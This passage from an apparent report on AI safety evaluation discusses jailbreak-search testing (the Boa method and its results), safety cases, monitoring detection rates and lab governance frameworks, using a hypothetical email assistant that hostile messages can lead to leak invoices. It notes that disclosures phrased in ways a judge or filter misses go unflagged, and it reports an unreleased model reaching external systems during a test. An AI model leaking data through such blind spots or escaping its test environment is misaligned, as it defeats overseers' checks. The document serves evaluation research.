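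Even simple proofs can rest on a poor assumption. Bernot remarks that more than half of the "proved" factorial programs accept a negative number and loop forever, because the proofs cover only the intended inputs.

The company would like to prove that its email assistant never acts on an instruction from someone without authority. Nobody has defined this rule precisely enough for a proof checker, because it depends on what a message means and who is entitled to decide what. The company could prove something narrower, such as that the mail server never delivers the assistant's emails to an address outside an approved list, whatever the model writes. That would justify saying that the assistant cannot get the invoice to an unapproved address by email, but it could still put the invoice in a calendar invitation or give the user a false answer.

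### Searching a model's possible replies

A tester could search through all the replies a model is reasonably likely to give to a prompt, instead of sampling a few. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) call this the *jailbreak oracle problem* in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*. Given a model, a prompt, a method of choosing words and a judge, they ask whether any reply that the judge labels a jailbreak has a probability above a threshold.

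The threshold depends on the reply's length, because any particular long reply is very improbable. Lin and colleagues estimate the probability of a typical reply of that length, and in most of their tests they search for jailbreaks at least one ten-thousandth as probable.

A model that chooses each token, or fragment of text, from ten candidates can write 10²⁰ different replies of only 20 tokens. The team's program, Boa, first samples ten replies normally. If none is a jailbreak, it builds a tree of possible replies and uses scores from a judging model to explore the most promising branches first. It stops when it finds a jailbreak, runs out of branches above the threshold, or reaches its ten-minute limit.

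Only the second outcome supports an upper limit, and it can be rare. The reported percentages imply the following results for two models on 128 harmful prompts.

| Model | Jailbreak found | No branches left | Time ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 | 8 | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17 | 58 | 53 |

For the smaller model, Boa found no jailbreak on 97 prompts, but it completed the search on only eight of them. A tester who counted all 97 as safe would be including 89 where the search had stopped early.

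A completed search also applies only to one prompt and one way of choosing words. When Lin and colleagues made the smaller model choose from a fixed number of candidates at each step, the share of prompts with a jailbreak rose from 24% to over 90%.

The result still depends on the judge, because searching every likely reply removes the uncertainty from sampling but doesn't change the judge's detection rate. Suppose the judge doesn't recognise an invoice total written in words. The search may reach thousands of replies in which the email assistant discloses the total that way, but it will report none of them.

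A long search also gives the judge many chances to flag a reply by mistake, but Boa returns that reply, so a person can check it.

### Safety cases

A certificate for one test rarely settles whether a system is safe enough to use. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers combine many kinds of evidence in a *safety case*, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk. A safety case divides a main claim into smaller claims, each supported by tests, proofs or operating procedures.

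For the email assistant, the main claim might be that strangers will obtain at most two invoices a year. One supporting claim is that the certificate's 0.16% limit also holds in real use. With 100,000 hostile messages a year, that limit allows up to 160 disclosures. A second supporting claim is that a separate filter on outgoing mail stops 99% of these, which would leave at most 1.6 a year.

This calculation works only if the filter catches 99% of the disclosures the assistant makes in practice. If the assistant discloses invoices only in ways the filter doesn't recognise, all 160 could get through. The safety case should therefore include evidence of how the filter performs on the assistant's own failures. The tester can collect some by also running the planted cases through the filter.

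In its September 2026 document, OpenAI proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power is difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability.

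### What developers and governments ask for

Rules for when a developer may release a model often rely on judgement rather than a number. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, allows the company to deploy a model with "High" capability only once the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", which sets neither a maximum compliance rate nor a minimum detection rate. An internal group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders decide whether to accept the recommendation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began preparing a new version of the framework after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal test.

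OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out several layers of protection. The company runs models in isolated environments during research, tests and closely monitors them during internal use, and adds protections against misuse before release. The document also covers how OpenAI responds to and discloses incidents. But the company can respond only after someone notices a problem, so its response depends on the monitoring's detection rate.

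Legal requirements now apply too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company assesses catastrophic risks under California law and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. It also draws on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework.

OpenAI has suggested a common rule that laboratories demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models exceed agreed levels of capability. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how a laboratory would pass the check. Requiring a certain detection rate on planted cases would be one way to define a pass.

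Outside assessors could measure that rate. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. An assessor who plants the cases without describing them to the monitoring team would get a more convincing figure than a developer who tests a monitor on examples it was built to catch.

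### Uses that need no certificate

Many good uses of marker tests require only the weakest claims. A failed probe gives the developer a transcript of a specific fault, which is useful even if the script misses most other faults. A developer who finds and fixes ten ways to make the assistant leak an invoice has probably improved it, whatever the script's detection rate.

Tests can also rank systems, but only if they miss about the same share of compliance in each. Suppose one assistant complies in 4% of probes and the script catches 90% of those cases, while another complies in 6% and the script catches half. The marker rates are then 3.6% for the first and 3.0% for the second, so the second looks better even though it complies more often.

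In Lin and colleagues' results, which of two models ranks as more vulnerable depends on the method. When they simply sampled replies, they found jailbreaks for 11.7% of prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and 14.1% on Qwen 2.5 32B. With Boa, they found them for 24.2% and 16.4%, which makes Llama the more vulnerable model. Large differences between models are more reliable. Both methods found jailbreaks for more than 90% of prompts on Vicuna, an older model, and for less than 10% on Llama 2.

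Tests can improve a decision without settling how safe the system is. A 2023 UK government document on emerging safety practices says that evaluations help to "inform better decisions" about training, securing and deploying models.

Suppose the company is considering having staff approve every email before the assistant sends it. Approval would cost £5,000 a year in staff time, each leaked invoice costs £1,000, and the assistant reads 1,000 hostile messages a year. At the certificate's limit of 0.16%, leaks would cost up to £1,600 a year, so approval isn't worth the expense. That would change only if the true compliance rate were above 0.5%, about three times the limit. The company therefore only needs enough evidence that errors in the certificate's assumptions don't make the limit too low by a factor of three. If each leak cost £100,000 instead, approval would be worthwhile even at the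 0.16% limit.
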